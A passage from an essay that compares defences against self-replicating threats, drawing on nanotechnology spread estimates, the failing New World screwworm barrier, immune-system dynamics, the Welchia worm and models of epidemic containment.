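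Air travel does the same for human diseases. Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing, in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (2013), replaced kilometres with an "effective distance" based on passenger traffic. If a fraction P of the travellers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance from the first to the second is 1 − ln(P). A destination that receives 10 per cent of the travellers is 3.3 units away, and one that receives 0.1 per cent is 7.9 units away, even if it is closer on a map. For journeys with several legs, they added up the effective distances of the legs and used the shortest route. Arrival times in the 2003 SARS epidemic and the 2009 influenza pandemic followed effective distance closely and geographical distance poorly.

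The delay is logarithmic because, while an epidemic grows exponentially at its source, a tenfold cut in travel delays the first infected arrival only until there are ten times as many cases. That takes 2.3 replication times, or about a week if the replication time is three days. A 99 per cent cut delays it by about two weeks. Travel restrictions therefore give people time to prepare, but they rarely keep an infection out unless they are almost complete or somebody ends the outbreak at its source.

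### Many release points

An attacker that starts in many places needs no long jumps. Freitas calculated how long replicators moving at 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, would take to cover the Earth from evenly spread sites:

| Release sites | Distance between neighbouring sites | Minimum time to cover the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
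| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |

The time is the square root of the Earth's surface area per site, divided by the speed, so having 100 times as many sites cuts the time to a tenth. For one site, this gives 26 days, which Freitas rounded up. Real times would be longer because the wind doesn't blow steadily outwards from a release site. Oceans would also hinder replicators that feed on living things and cannot fly, because by his estimate 99.98 per cent of living matter is on land.

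Beyond about a thousand sites, replication time limits the attacker more than travel time does. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds, one of Freitas's smallest robots would need about 21 hours to multiply enough to consume the living world, even if distance didn't matter. Ten thousand of them would need about 18 hours, three times as long as the travel time in the table.

When attackers spread from many sites, defenders also lose their advantage at the edge. Ten thousand equal, separate circles have 100 times as much front as one circle with the same total area, and a mobile force that could hold one front would have to be in 10,000 places. Defenders already present at each site are much less affected, because each still faces only a local spore.

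### Kurzweil's quiet seeding

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, combined the slow front and the many sites in one scenario. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) estimated that replicating nanorobots could consume the living world in about three hours if distance were no obstacle, but that a front of such small machines would take weeks to circle the globe. In a talk published the same year, Kurzweil (2006) said people would see this front coming and could deal with it.

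He therefore thought the real danger was an attack that began slowly. Over several weeks, the robots would spread everywhere while using only one in every thousand trillion of the carbon atoms in living things. Then, when triggered, they would all multiply in place, which would take about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. These two stages are a geographical version of Freitas's build and destroy phases.

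Freitas's figure for the carbon in living things implies that the hidden robots would weigh about a kilogram in total. If they were his smallest design, every square metre of land would hold over 4,000 of them among trillions of soil bacteria. Satellites would not detect them, but a programme that sampled soil for such machines could find them almost anywhere.

Kurzweil's estimate of 90 minutes is too short because it leaves out heat. At 100 megajoules per kilogram of robots, the last doubling would release several thousand times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, so the robots would have to slow down or overheat. Even so, a defence that relied on seeing a front would fail, because there would be none. Because the seeds would begin as isolated spores, standing defenders could still destroy them if the defenders were dense enough everywhere to find each spore before it multiplied.

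### A barrier made of flies

People have held a barrier against one real attacker, the New World screwworm, for decades. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat living flesh. A severe infestation can kill an animal within two weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how factories breed the fly in huge numbers, sterilise it with radiation and release it from aircraft and on the ground. Females generally mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

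This defence has a critical size too. Suppose a wild population of N flies would normally multiply by λ in each generation, and S sterile flies compete for mates on equal terms. A fraction N/(N + S) of the matings are then fertile, so the next generation has λN²/(N + S) flies. The population shrinks if N is below the critical size, S/(λ − 1). If λ is 5 and there are 9 million sterile flies in every generation, the critical size is 2.25 million. A million wild flies become 500,000, then about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, then die out. Three million wild flies grow to 3.75 million in one generation.

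The last wild flies are the easiest to eliminate, because sterile males look for females by themselves and make up a larger share of the males a wild female meets as wild flies dwindle. A patrol, by contrast, has more trouble finding attackers as they become rarer.

The campaign began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962, and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*. Texas was the last American state to be free of the fly, in 1982. Progress there had been uneven. US cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*.

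*An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* gives the numbers of sterile flies that cleared Central America. The last column shows each country's number divided by its area.

| Country | Sterile flies a week | Free of screwworm, or last case | Flies a week per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 115 million | 1994 | about 1,060 |
| Belize | 24 million | 1994 | about 1,040 |
| El Salvador | 24 million | 1995 | about 1,140 |
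| Honduras | 120 million | 1996 | about 1,070 |
| Nicaragua | 120 million | 1997 | about 920 |

All five countries used close to 1,000 flies per square kilometre each week, so the cost of clearing land depended mainly on its area. Keeping the cleared land free of the fly was much cheaper. The barrier ran through the Darién, the forested region where Panama meets Colombia, and used about 20 million flies a week. The border there is about 340 kilometres long, compared with more than 3,100 for the border between the United States and Mexico. But the barrier could never be abandoned, because the fly still lives in much of South America.

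From 2012, the United States spent about $20 million a year on the 20 million flies a week and on fieldwork in the barrier zone, or about $19 per thousand flies. *An early female lethal system of the New World screwworm* puts the cost of rearing the larvae at about $1 per thousand, so most of the money went on other things.

### How the barrier failed

In 2022, inspectors confirmed 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since Panama eliminated the fly in 2006. The factory in Panama raised its output from 20 to 24 million flies a week, and monthly cases fell by 30 per cent from August to September. But in January 2023 the fly spread beyond the zone, and by July Panama had declared a nationwide outbreak. It reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and Texas on 3 June 2026.

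No government has announced why the barrier failed. The Congressional Research Service lists several suggestions from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and from researchers:

- the number of cattle in the Darién had risen from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022
- farmers knew too little about treating wounds
- supplies for breeding sterile flies had become scarcer and worse
- the sterile strain, after many years in the factory, may have become less attractive to wild females

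In the simple model, these changes could add up. More cattle mean more wounds to breed in, so wild flies multiply faster. If sterile males become half as successful at mating, the critical size halves. An extra 4 million flies a week could not make up for changes that large, but nobody has measured how large the actual changes were.

The reserve was certainly too small once the fly had broken through. At the density used in the 1990s, 24 million flies a week are enough for about 24,000 square kilometres, and Panama alone has an area of about 75,000. The fly then travelled roughly 3,300 kilometres to Texas in 41 months, or about 80 kilometres a month. Lorries probably carried it part of the way. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement and illegal livestock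 trade, among other causes.

Travelling pets may also carry screwworm over long distances. Five days after the first Texan case, the USDA's animal health service (APHIS) confirmed another in Andrews County, more than 400 kilometres away. Early reports indicated that the animal, a dog, had recently been in Mexico (APHIS, *USDA Confirms Two Additional Cases of New World Screwworm*, 2026).

Defenders can recover from a long jump if they catch the new outbreak while it is small. The screwworm fly appeared among wild deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, and nobody knows how it got there. Defenders used sterile flies, treatment and surveillance to eliminate it by March 2017, at a cost of about $3.2 million.

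### Where things stood in late 2026

The first months in the United States looked like a success. In early September, Brooke Rollins, the Secretary of Agriculture, pointed out that there were only three active cases. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the fly for the USDA, had warned in July that the numbers probably would not stay low. KSL and KEDT give the official counts, from which the September figure follows by subtraction:

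| Month of 2026 | New animal cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| June | 30 |
| July | 14 |
| August | 4 |
| September | 3 |
| October | 36 |
| November, to the 29th | 104 |

From October to November, cases grew at a rate that would double them about every three weeks, though some of the rise may have come from more searching. Of the 191 cases since June, 97 were still active on 29 November. They were in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and Texas restricted animal movements in parts of 45 counties. Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases by late October, according to the US public health agency CDC's page *New World Screwworm Outbreak*. CDC knew of no human case acquired in the United States.

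Weather explains part of the pattern. The fly does badly in great heat as well as in cold, so the summer lull may have been partly due to heat rather than the defenders' work. In KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026), Arizona's state veterinarian, Ryan Wolker, said an unusually warm autumn and moisture from two hurricanes had helped the fly there. About three days below 9 °C would kill many of the flies, but southern Arizona does not reliably get that cold. Florida and California, where the fly could thrive all winter, have imposed strict rules on animals arriving from Arizona.

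There are too few sterile flies to cover all the places at risk. In January, the USDA moved its 100 million flies a week to the Mexican border and a strip reaching about 50 miles into Texas, according to APHIS's *USDA Shifts Sterile Fly Dispersal Efforts to Defend U.S. Border* (2026). At the release density used in the 1990s, that number covers about 100,000 square kilometres, or a seventh of Texas. In late November, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that the shortage was hampering efforts to fight screwworm.

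Fly production is growing slowly. A second factory opened in southern Mexico in June 2026, and a third is due to open in Texas in April 2027, more than four years after the fly left the barrier zone. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Büyükbaş hayvanlar için haftada 300 milyon sinek üretecekler* reports that the Texan plant will make 100 million flies a week at first and 300 million later.

The United States has been reopening its border to Mexican cattle, with inspections. APHIS (2026) lists four ports with opening dates between 24 August and 30 November. According to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases around the beginning of December, and some ranchers wanted the imports stopped again. The USDA refused. There is no public evidence that the reopened ports caused the surge, but any shipment could cause a long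 jump if inspectors miss an infested animal.

### What a barrier needs

A barrier has to be wider than the attacker's usual jump. When vehicles or aircraft carry the attacker, no affordable width is enough, so defenders also have to prevent long jumps by inspecting or stopping the traffic. The screwworm defence does this by combining sterile flies with controls on the movement of animals.

It also needs constant upkeep for as long as attackers survive on the other side, and more upkeep when conditions favour them. Decades of success make this spending hard to justify. Between late 2023 and May 2026, the USDA committed about $1 billion of emergency money to the screwworm, which would have paid for the old barrier for 50 years. Feeding extra larvae is cheap once a factory exists, but about $726 million of that money was for building the one in Texas.

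The reserve for a breach must match the area the attacker will occupy before the reserve arrives. If a fly advances 500 kilometres in six months along an isthmus 100 kilometres wide, it occupies 50,000 square kilometres, and clearing them takes about 50 million sterile flies a week. On open land it can spread over a half-circle of almost 400,000 square kilometres, and clearing that takes almost 400 million a week. Another six months' delay doubles the reserve needed on the isthmus and quadruples it on open land.

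## Should the defenders replicate too?

Every sterile fly in the screwworm campaign has to come from a factory, because the flies are irradiated so that they can't breed. Defenders that could copy themselves would not depend on factory output, and their numbers could grow the way the attackers' numbers do. But releasing them would carry some of the same dangers as the attackers they were built to stop, because they would also be self-replicating.

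### Two growth rates

Suppose that A₀ attackers multiply at rate r while D₀ defenders multiply at rate g. After time t, the ratio of attackers to defenders is

(A₀/D₀) × e^((r − g)t)

If g is greater than r, the ratio falls, and the defenders catch up after

t = ln(A₀/D₀)/(g − r)

Growing slightly faster than the attackers helps defenders very little if they start far behind. Suppose attackers outnumber defenders a million to one at the start, and the attackers double every 60 minutes and the defenders every 40. Then r is 0.69 per hour, g is 1.04, and the defenders catch up after 40 hours. Unless something else slows the attackers, they double 40 times by then, a trillionfold increase, and whatever they were attacking is probably gone. If the defenders double every 20 minutes instead, they catch up in 10 hours, and the attackers grow only a thousandfold.

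Suppose the attackers double every 40 minutes and the defenders every 60. Defenders who start behind can never catch up, so they need a head start. If they begin a million times as numerous as the attackers, they stay in the majority for 40 hours and have to win within that time. Doubling the head start adds only two hours.

These formulas don't include fighting between the two sides. The neutrophil experiments showed that defenders can shrink a small population of attackers once aD exceeds r, and defenders that multiply at any rate will eventually reach that threshold. This takes a time of ln(r/(aD₀))/g, or about ten doublings if they start with a thousandth of the number needed. So g doesn't have to exceed r, provided the attackers are still few when the defenders reach the threshold. If the attackers are already so numerous that handling time limits the defenders, defenders that multiply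 more slowly than the attackers will lose.

### T cells against faster microbes

Vertebrates have relied on multiplying defenders for hundreds of millions of years. Their innate defences, such as skin, neutrophils and certain blood proteins, respond to features that many microbes share, and act within minutes or hours. Adaptive immunity depends on T cells and B cells, each of which carries a randomly assembled receptor that fits only a few molecular shapes. An infection activates the few cells whose receptors fit, and these must then multiply, so the response takes days.

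Yoon, Kim and Braciale (2010), in *The Cell Cycle Time of CD8+ T Cells Responding In Vivo*, cite evidence that an individual has several hundred to about 1,000 CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells, for any one target. To measure how fast these cells divide, they gave mice influenza-recognising T cells loaded with a dye that halves in brightness at each division. After the mice caught influenza, the cells hardly divided for 72 hours. Over the next six hours, the dividing cells divided an average of 3.2 times, or about once every two hours. They slowed down after four or five divisions.

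That is unusually fast for a mammalian cell, but it applies only to the quickest cells. In the experiment for which Yoon and colleagues give a breakdown, about 63 per cent of the T cells had not divided by hour 78. Assuming no cells arrived, left or died, the whole population grew by only about a third in those six hours. Lewis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *CD8 T lymphocytes deploy embryonic cell cycle control mechanisms*, measured whole populations of activated mouse T cells in culture and found an average doubling time of 7.5 hours.

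The table compares these figures with measurements of fast-growing bacteria from *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024) and *Differential replication dynamics for large and small Vibrio chromosomes affect gene dosage*.

| Cells | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known bacterium | at its fastest | under 10 minutes |
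| *E. coli* | at its fastest | 20 minutes |
| *Vibrio parahaemolyticus* | rich broth, 37 °C | 12 to 14 minutes |
| *Vibrio parahaemolyticus* | poor broth, 37 °C | 50 to 60 minutes |
| Mouse T cells | first divisions of the quickest cells | about 2 hours |
| Mouse T cells | average in culture | 7.5 hours |
| Mouse fibroblasts (connective tissue cells) | average in culture | 22.5 hours |

In the time an average T cell takes to divide once, *E. coli* growing at full speed could double 22 times, turning one bacterium into several million. CD8 T cells mostly fight viruses and other microbes that live inside cells, but the B cells that make antibodies against bacteria outside cells also need days to multiply.

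An animal survives this mainly because its innate defences keep the infection small in the meantime. Bacteria that doubled every hour for a week would outweigh the Earth. If innate defenders destroy 23 of every 24 new bacteria, the population doubles only once a day and grows 128-fold in the week. The specialised defenders then need to add only a little more killing to make the population shrink. Bacteria also tend to grow more slowly in the body than in rich broth, and *E. coli* in rabbit skin took about an hour to double.

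Each specialised defender also does a lot. A B cell that has matured into a plasma cell can release thousands of antibody molecules a second. These stick to microbes and mark them for neutrophils to swallow. Antibodies cannot copy themselves, so the body uses replicating cells to mass-produce defenders that do not replicate.

After the infection, some of the T and B cells remain as memory cells. In the model in *Integrating Antimicrobial Therapy with Host Immunity to Fight Drug-Resistant Infections*, bacteria cannot establish themselves if the number of immune cells already present exceeds the bacteria's growth rate divided by the rate at which each cell kills, which is the same threshold as r/a. A second infection by the same microbe usually ends quickly because memory cells are already there to fight it.

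The contest can also end without either side eliminating the other. *Unravelling the Relationship between Animal Growth and Immune Response during Micro-Parasitic Infections* describes a model in which the host may clear the infection, die, or carry a small number of pathogens indefinitely. The last outcome is more likely when the defenders kill quickly relative to the pathogen's growth. A plausible reason is that defenders that multiply only in response to attackers lose their stimulus before finding them all.

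### Antibodies that evolve and pathogens that change

The first antibodies against a new microbe often fit it poorly. B cells improve them in clusters called germinal centres, which form in the lymph nodes and spleen. As the B cells divide there, an enzyme mutates their antibody genes at about a million times the rate elsewhere in the genome. Most of the changes are useless or harmful, but the cells compete for samples of the microbe and for help from T cells, and those whose receptors bind best survive to divide and mutate again. Over a few weeks, this natural selection can produce antibodies that bind a hundred times as tightly as the first ones.

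Pathogens evolve too. The parasite that causes African sleeping sickness has a coat made of millions of copies of one protein, and its genome holds more than a thousand genes and gene fragments for other coats. By the time antibodies have cleared most of the parasites, a few have switched to a different coat. These multiply, and the host has to select and multiply a new set of B cells.

In the equation from earlier sections, a change of coat reduces the search rate, a, almost to zero, so no number of existing defenders is enough. *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* compares this with escape by faster growth. By its equations, a mutant can withstand twice as much immunity if either immune cells kill it half as fast or it multiplies twice as fast.

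Delay makes escape more likely. Suppose one copy in a million carries a change that hides it. If the defenders destroy the attackers when there are 10,000, the chance that one has escaped is about 1 per cent. If they wait until there are 10 million, about ten hidden copies will have appeared. An engineer who designs an attacking machine can deliberately change its surface to hide it.

### Large stocks or replicating defenders

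The same question arose for machines in March 2000, on the mailing list where the 1997 debate had taken place. Kluytmans (2000) argued that a defence doesn't have to be perfect if it has more resources in reserve. A defender with 100 times as many machines as the attacker wins if each of its machines is more than 1 per cent as effective as an enemy machine. This agrees with Lanchester's linear law. Under the square law, anything above 0.01 per cent would be enough.

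However, a hundredfold lead over attackers that replicate disappears in fewer than seven doublings. In *Re: A perfect nanodefence*, a member posting as Zero Powers (2000) objected that a single attacker that got through could become billions. He also asked why anyone should expect the defenders to have such a large advantage, when one good idea might matter more than resources.

Billy Brown (2000), in *RE: A perfect nanodefence*, replied that the shield would have defences throughout its interior. He expected sensors to pass an intruder many times a second, and a fight between two machines to take milliseconds, while copying would take perhaps tens of seconds. If he was right, a modest stock of defenders could destroy intruders long before they multiplied. The sensor rate is doubtful, because Brown did not calculate how many machines it would require, and the monitors that Freitas proposed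 for the human body would reach each cell only once a day.

Freitas also preferred large stocks of defenders, ideally ones that could not replicate, so that releasing them would add little risk to the environment. In a passage quoted in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, he also proposed factories that could make non-replicating defenders designed for a specific threat. Kurzweil agreed that this would be enough at first, but he expected hostile machines to become more varied and intelligent, and thought the defenders would then have to replicate on the spot. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that "a static non-replicating immune system is not going to work", and that biology had "learned" the same lesson.

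Biology supports him less than he suggests. Neutrophils do not divide, so the bone marrow has to make about 100 billion of them a day. T and B cells multiply mostly in lymph nodes and the spleen, away from the infection. The body's arrangement is therefore fairly close to Freitas's plan, except that its factories are cells that multiply. Freitas's plan can also adapt, since the plan's factories can switch to a new design when the attacker changes.

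Kurzweil has a stronger case on speed. Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that a molecular factory could make its own mass of products in about 1,000 seconds. In that time, 100 kilograms of factories would make 100 kilograms of defenders, while one kilogram of self-replicating defenders with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would grow to only 2.7 kilograms. But the replicating defenders would overtake the factories' total output after 1.8 hours. Even a thousand tonnes of factories would stay ahead for only 4.6 hours. Replication is therefore better than factories and stockpiles in a long fight, if the defenders can find enough material, but worse in a short one.

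A compromise is to let the factories replicate, but only in guarded places, and to send out defenders that cannot replicate. Freitas and Merkle recommend this division for manufacturing in general, partly because a medical device without machinery for copying itself would be simpler, smaller and more efficient. The drawback is that the attackers keep multiplying while reinforcements travel.

### Autoimmunity, cancer and copying errors

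Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that a shield of small machines might develop autoimmune problems and attack the living world. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks its own body, as in type 1 diabetes, where T cells destroy the cells that make insulin.

Defenders that multiply are especially dangerous when they attack the wrong target. *An age-dependent branching process model for the analysis of CFSE-labeling experiments* explains that CD8 T cells normally stop after a limited number of divisions, and that most die within days. But when their target is the animal's own tissue, new T cells keep encountering it, and the attack can continue for life.

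Before T cells mature, the body destroys many that react to its own tissue. *The growth threshold conjecture* proposes that T cells also attack or tolerate a target partly according to how fast it grows. That would protect healthy tissue, most of which grows slowly, but it would also make it easier for slow-growing attackers to escape. A related model in *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* predicts that a slow-growing target can even make the immune system tolerate a fast-growing one. Both ideas are theoretical, but a defence that tolerated slow growth would be badly suited to Kurzweil's scenario of quiet seeding.

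A large response has a drawback even when it hits the right target. In the model in *Coevolutionary Immune System Dynamics Driving Pathogen Speciation*, T cells that multiply against one pathogen crowd out other T cells, leaving the body with a less varied set of them for the next infection.

Defenders can also escape control. Leukaemias and lymphomas are cancers of blood and immune cells that no longer respond to signals to stop dividing. Many lymphomas begin with B cells in germinal centres, where the rapid mutation that improves antibodies can also contribute to cancer.

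Machines would make copying errors too. Freitas's system for inspecting the living world needs about 10²¹ monitors. If those monitors built themselves by replication, and one copy in a trillion had an error that left it able to replicate, there would be about a billion such errors. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, suggest encrypting each machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy would then fail to work instead of mutating. The guidelines also suggest termination dates and dependence on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. These are good precautions against accidents, but someone who steals the design can remove them.

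*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* answers Joy by pointing out that nobody would be better off without an immune system. This is true, but an autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, whereas a worldwide defence system with a single design could fail everywhere at once. The comparison with biology therefore supports having many separate defences, like the "islands" that Sandberg expected in 1997.

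Fighting inside a person is a problem even if the defenders make no mistakes. Zero Powers disliked the idea of billions of machines fighting to the death in his brain, and Brown conceded that this was "the big problem with personal defenses".

### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, about a week after a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, somebody released a replicating defender, known as Welchia or Nachi. This worm entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster if it was present, and tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw (Bekker 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). It could also enter some computers through a second flaw, which Blaster did not use.

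Welchia had the right target and a suitable remedy, and UC Davis' *Campus Identifies 'Nachi' (aka 'Welchia') Internet Worm* noted that it would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004. But the same notice listed random restarts among the worm's symptoms and warned of heavy network traffic. Each copy searched for new machines by sending large numbers of "pings", short messages that check whether a computer is there. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* recorded a remarkable rise in this traffic.

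The security company Symantec (2003) raised its threat rating for Welchia from level two to level four because the worm was causing severe disruption inside large companies, where some employees could not reach critical parts of the network. Symantec added that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, so the worm meant to fight Blaster was hindering other efforts to remove it.

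Most of this damage came from Welchia's search for computers to enter. Each new copy added traffic, and nobody could tell the copies to slow down. The termination date was more than four months away, too late to limit a disruption that began within days. Welchia was one unauthorised program, and a careful team could have built a version that searched with less traffic. But the team still could not have tested it on every computer it would enter, and the owners had not agreed to let it in.

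Kurzweil's own example of a successful technological immune system is the software that protects computers from viruses. That software generally does not spread by itself. Companies send updates from central servers to programs that computer owners have installed, so they can respond quickly to a new virus and withdraw a faulty update.

### Machines that wait for instructions

Ralph Merkle proposed a similar arrangement for molecular machines, called the broadcast architecture. A self-contained replicator carries its own plans and a computer to read them. In Merkle's design, one central computer holds the plans and broadcasts simple instructions, for example as pressure waves, to many small constructors. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called the constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to decode an instruction such as to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Together they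 can build more constructors, but a constructor that escapes receives no instructions, so it cannot copy itself.

Freitas and Merkle compare this with a living cell, where the nucleus keeps the DNA and sends out messenger molecules that up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins. Freitas and Merkle list three advantages: the constructors can be smaller, the operator can quickly switch them to a new product, and they are "inherently safe" because they cannot act alone. Quick switching is especially useful to a defender. If an attacker changes its surface, the operator can send every constructor the design for a new weapon at once, while B cells need days or weeks to adapt.

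*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* objects that a determined opponent could redesign the constructors to store the instructions and pass them on, just as people defeated the copy protection on music files. This is a good objection to relying on the architecture to prevent attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to use it. It matters less for defensive machines, because their builders want to keep control of them, but the builders would still have to stop others from stealing and altering the machines.

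For defenders, the greater weakness is their dependence on the signal. An enemy can stop them from multiplying by jamming it, or take command of the whole force by imitating it. A besieged group may also be out of range. Viruses hijack cells by bringing in their own instructions, and the ribosomes build viral proteins because they cannot distinguish these instructions from the cell's own. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, wondered whether cells had evolved some form of encryption against such hijacking. Constructors could require a digital signature with every instruction, but checking it would require some of the computing power that Merkle had removed.

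## Protecting one person and protecting a population: the evidence from infectious disease

An immune system evolved to protect one body, while public health measures protect populations. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, point out that these aims can conflict. For example, vets may kill healthy animals on farms neighbouring an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease to stop it spreading. Usually the aims support each other, because someone who doesn't catch an infection can't pass it on.

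### How individual protection adds up

Let R be the reproduction number when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R(1 − p) others. The infection dies out if this is below 1, which means that p must be greater than

1 − 1/R

If R is 3, more than two-thirds of people must be immune. For measles, with an R of around 15, the threshold is 93 per cent.

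Measures that only reduce transmission also lower R, and their effects multiply:

| Protection | R | Doubling time | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.7 days | 94% |
| Halves transmission | 1.5 | 7 days | 58% |
| Halves transmission, then cuts the rest by a third | 1 | no growth | very few |

The doubling times use the approximation 0.69T/(R − 1) from Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. T is the average time between one infection and the next, here five days. The last column uses the standard equation for an epidemic that runs its course, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where z is the share infected.

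Neither measure alone would stop this epidemic, since the first leaves R at 1.5 and the second would leave it at 2. Together they bring R to 1, and any further reduction in R makes cases decline. A measure can therefore still be worth using even if it can't end an epidemic by itself.

Even poor masks can make a large difference if everyone wears them. Suppose a mask blocks 30 per cent of the germs its wearer breathes out and 30 per cent of those the wearer would breathe in. If everyone wears one, transmission falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of its level without masks, so these masks could serve as the first measure in the table. If only half the population wears them, R falls from 3 to about 2.2.

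Cleaner air protects everyone in a room, including people without masks, though it helps people talking face to face less. If ventilation replaces the air once an hour, adding a filter equivalent to another 2.5 air changes an hour reduces the concentration of an airborne germ to 1/3.5, or 29 per cent, of its previous level, provided nothing else removes the germ.

If R is 3, a vaccine that prevents 80 per cent of infections must reach more than 83 per cent of people to end the epidemic. One that prevents 60 per cent can't end it alone even if everybody takes it, because R would still be 1.2.

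### Protected populations and protected individuals

A population can be safe while many of its members have no protection of their own. In a city of a million people where R is 3 and 70 per cent are immune, each case causes an average of 0.9 others. Ten infected travellers would cause about 90 further cases before the infection died out. Each of the 300,000 people without immunity would have about a 0.03 per cent risk of infection, compared with 94 per cent in an unchecked epidemic.

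This protection depends on people mixing evenly. If the 300,000 live in one district and mostly meet one another, R among them is close to 3. In 1967, smallpox spread in the Nigerian town of Abakaliki, mainly among members of a church that refused vaccination. Schrom and colleagues note that a successful national vaccination campaign may lead people to skip booster doses, leaving local pockets where an outbreak can start.

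Conversely, one person can be fairly safe while the population is not. In an unchecked epidemic with an R of 3, the average person is exposed to enough infection to catch it 2.8 times over. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator, which covers the nose and mouth, cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. Someone who wore one constantly would still have a 25 per cent chance of infection. A full-face respirator, with an assumed fiftyfold reduction, would lower the chance to about 5 per cent, but one person wearing it would hardly change the epidemic.

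Suppose everyone wears half-masks, but only in the places where 70 per cent of transmission would occur. If the masks filter only incoming air, R falls from 3 to 1.1 and the epidemic continues. If they also cut what wearers breathe out to a tenth, R falls to 0.92 and the epidemic ends. A respirator that leaves a lone wearer with a one-in-four chance of infection can therefore protect a population if enough people use it.

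### Infections that spread before symptoms

When an infection has only a few cases in a large population, health workers can try to isolate every patient. Fraser and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. Let R be the average number of people each case infects without isolation, and let θ be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never have any. Even if health workers isolate every patient at the first symptom, each case still infects θR others on average. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R.

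Their estimates for four viruses show how much the timing of symptoms matters. The last column multiplies the upper ends of the two ranges.

| Virus | R | θ | Infections per case that perfect isolation would miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 0.4 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30 to 50% | 10 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | 5 |

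SARS patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. The 2003 epidemic killed at least 800 people but was contained without a vaccine. Even if isolation had been only 90 per cent effective, R would have been at most about 0.8. For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues predicted that health workers would also need to trace and quarantine patients' contacts, but that the two measures together would readily control an outbreak.

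They expected influenza to be very hard to control in this way. Their upper limit for R came from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, but a later reanalysis of deaths in the 1918 pandemic gave an R of only about 1.8. With that R and a θ of 40 per cent, perfect isolation would bring R down to 0.7. But if half of all infections are too mild to recognise and just as infectious as the rest, θ rises to 70 per cent and isolation only brings R down to almost 1.3, so influenza would still be hard to control.

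Covid-19 was also hard to control by isolating people with symptoms. In the best-fitting model in *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset*, 65 per cent of transmission from people who developed symptoms happened before the symptoms began. Three other models gave 49 to 56 per cent. If R is 3, isolating everyone at the first symptom only reduces R to about 2. Tracing helps because it can reach infected contacts before they feel ill, but it has to be fast. In a simulation described in the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, tracing and isolation succeeded for R above 2.5 only if less than 1 per cent of transmission came before symptoms. Fraser's condition allows up to 40 per cent when R is 2.5, but it assumes perfect, immediate isolation.

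### Stopping an influenza pandemic at its source

In 2005, bird flu was killing people in Southeast Asia, and two teams of modellers simulated what would happen if a strain there began to pass easily between humans. Both asked whether health services could eliminate the strain by limiting contact between people and giving them antiviral drugs before they fell ill.

One simulation covered 85 million people in Thailand and the surrounding border areas, and started with a single infection in the countryside. With an R of 1.5, cases stayed near the starting point for about 30 days, and the epidemic became nationwide between days 60 and 90. The measures could contain the following strains:

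| Measures | Highest R at which containment usually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Drugs for each patient's household, school and workplace, starting after 20 cases | 1.25 |
| Drugs for everyone within 5 km of a case | 1.5 |
| Drugs for the people living nearest, plus closed schools and workplaces | 1.7 |
| Drugs for everyone nearby, plus travel restrictions around the affected area | 1.8 |
| All of these combined | 1.9 |

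The modellers recommended a stockpile of 3 million courses of drugs. Health workers would need to reach about 90 per cent of the people in each target area, preferably within two days of a case. Successful containment usually ended with fewer than 200 cases. Even a failed attempt could delay widespread infection by a month or more.

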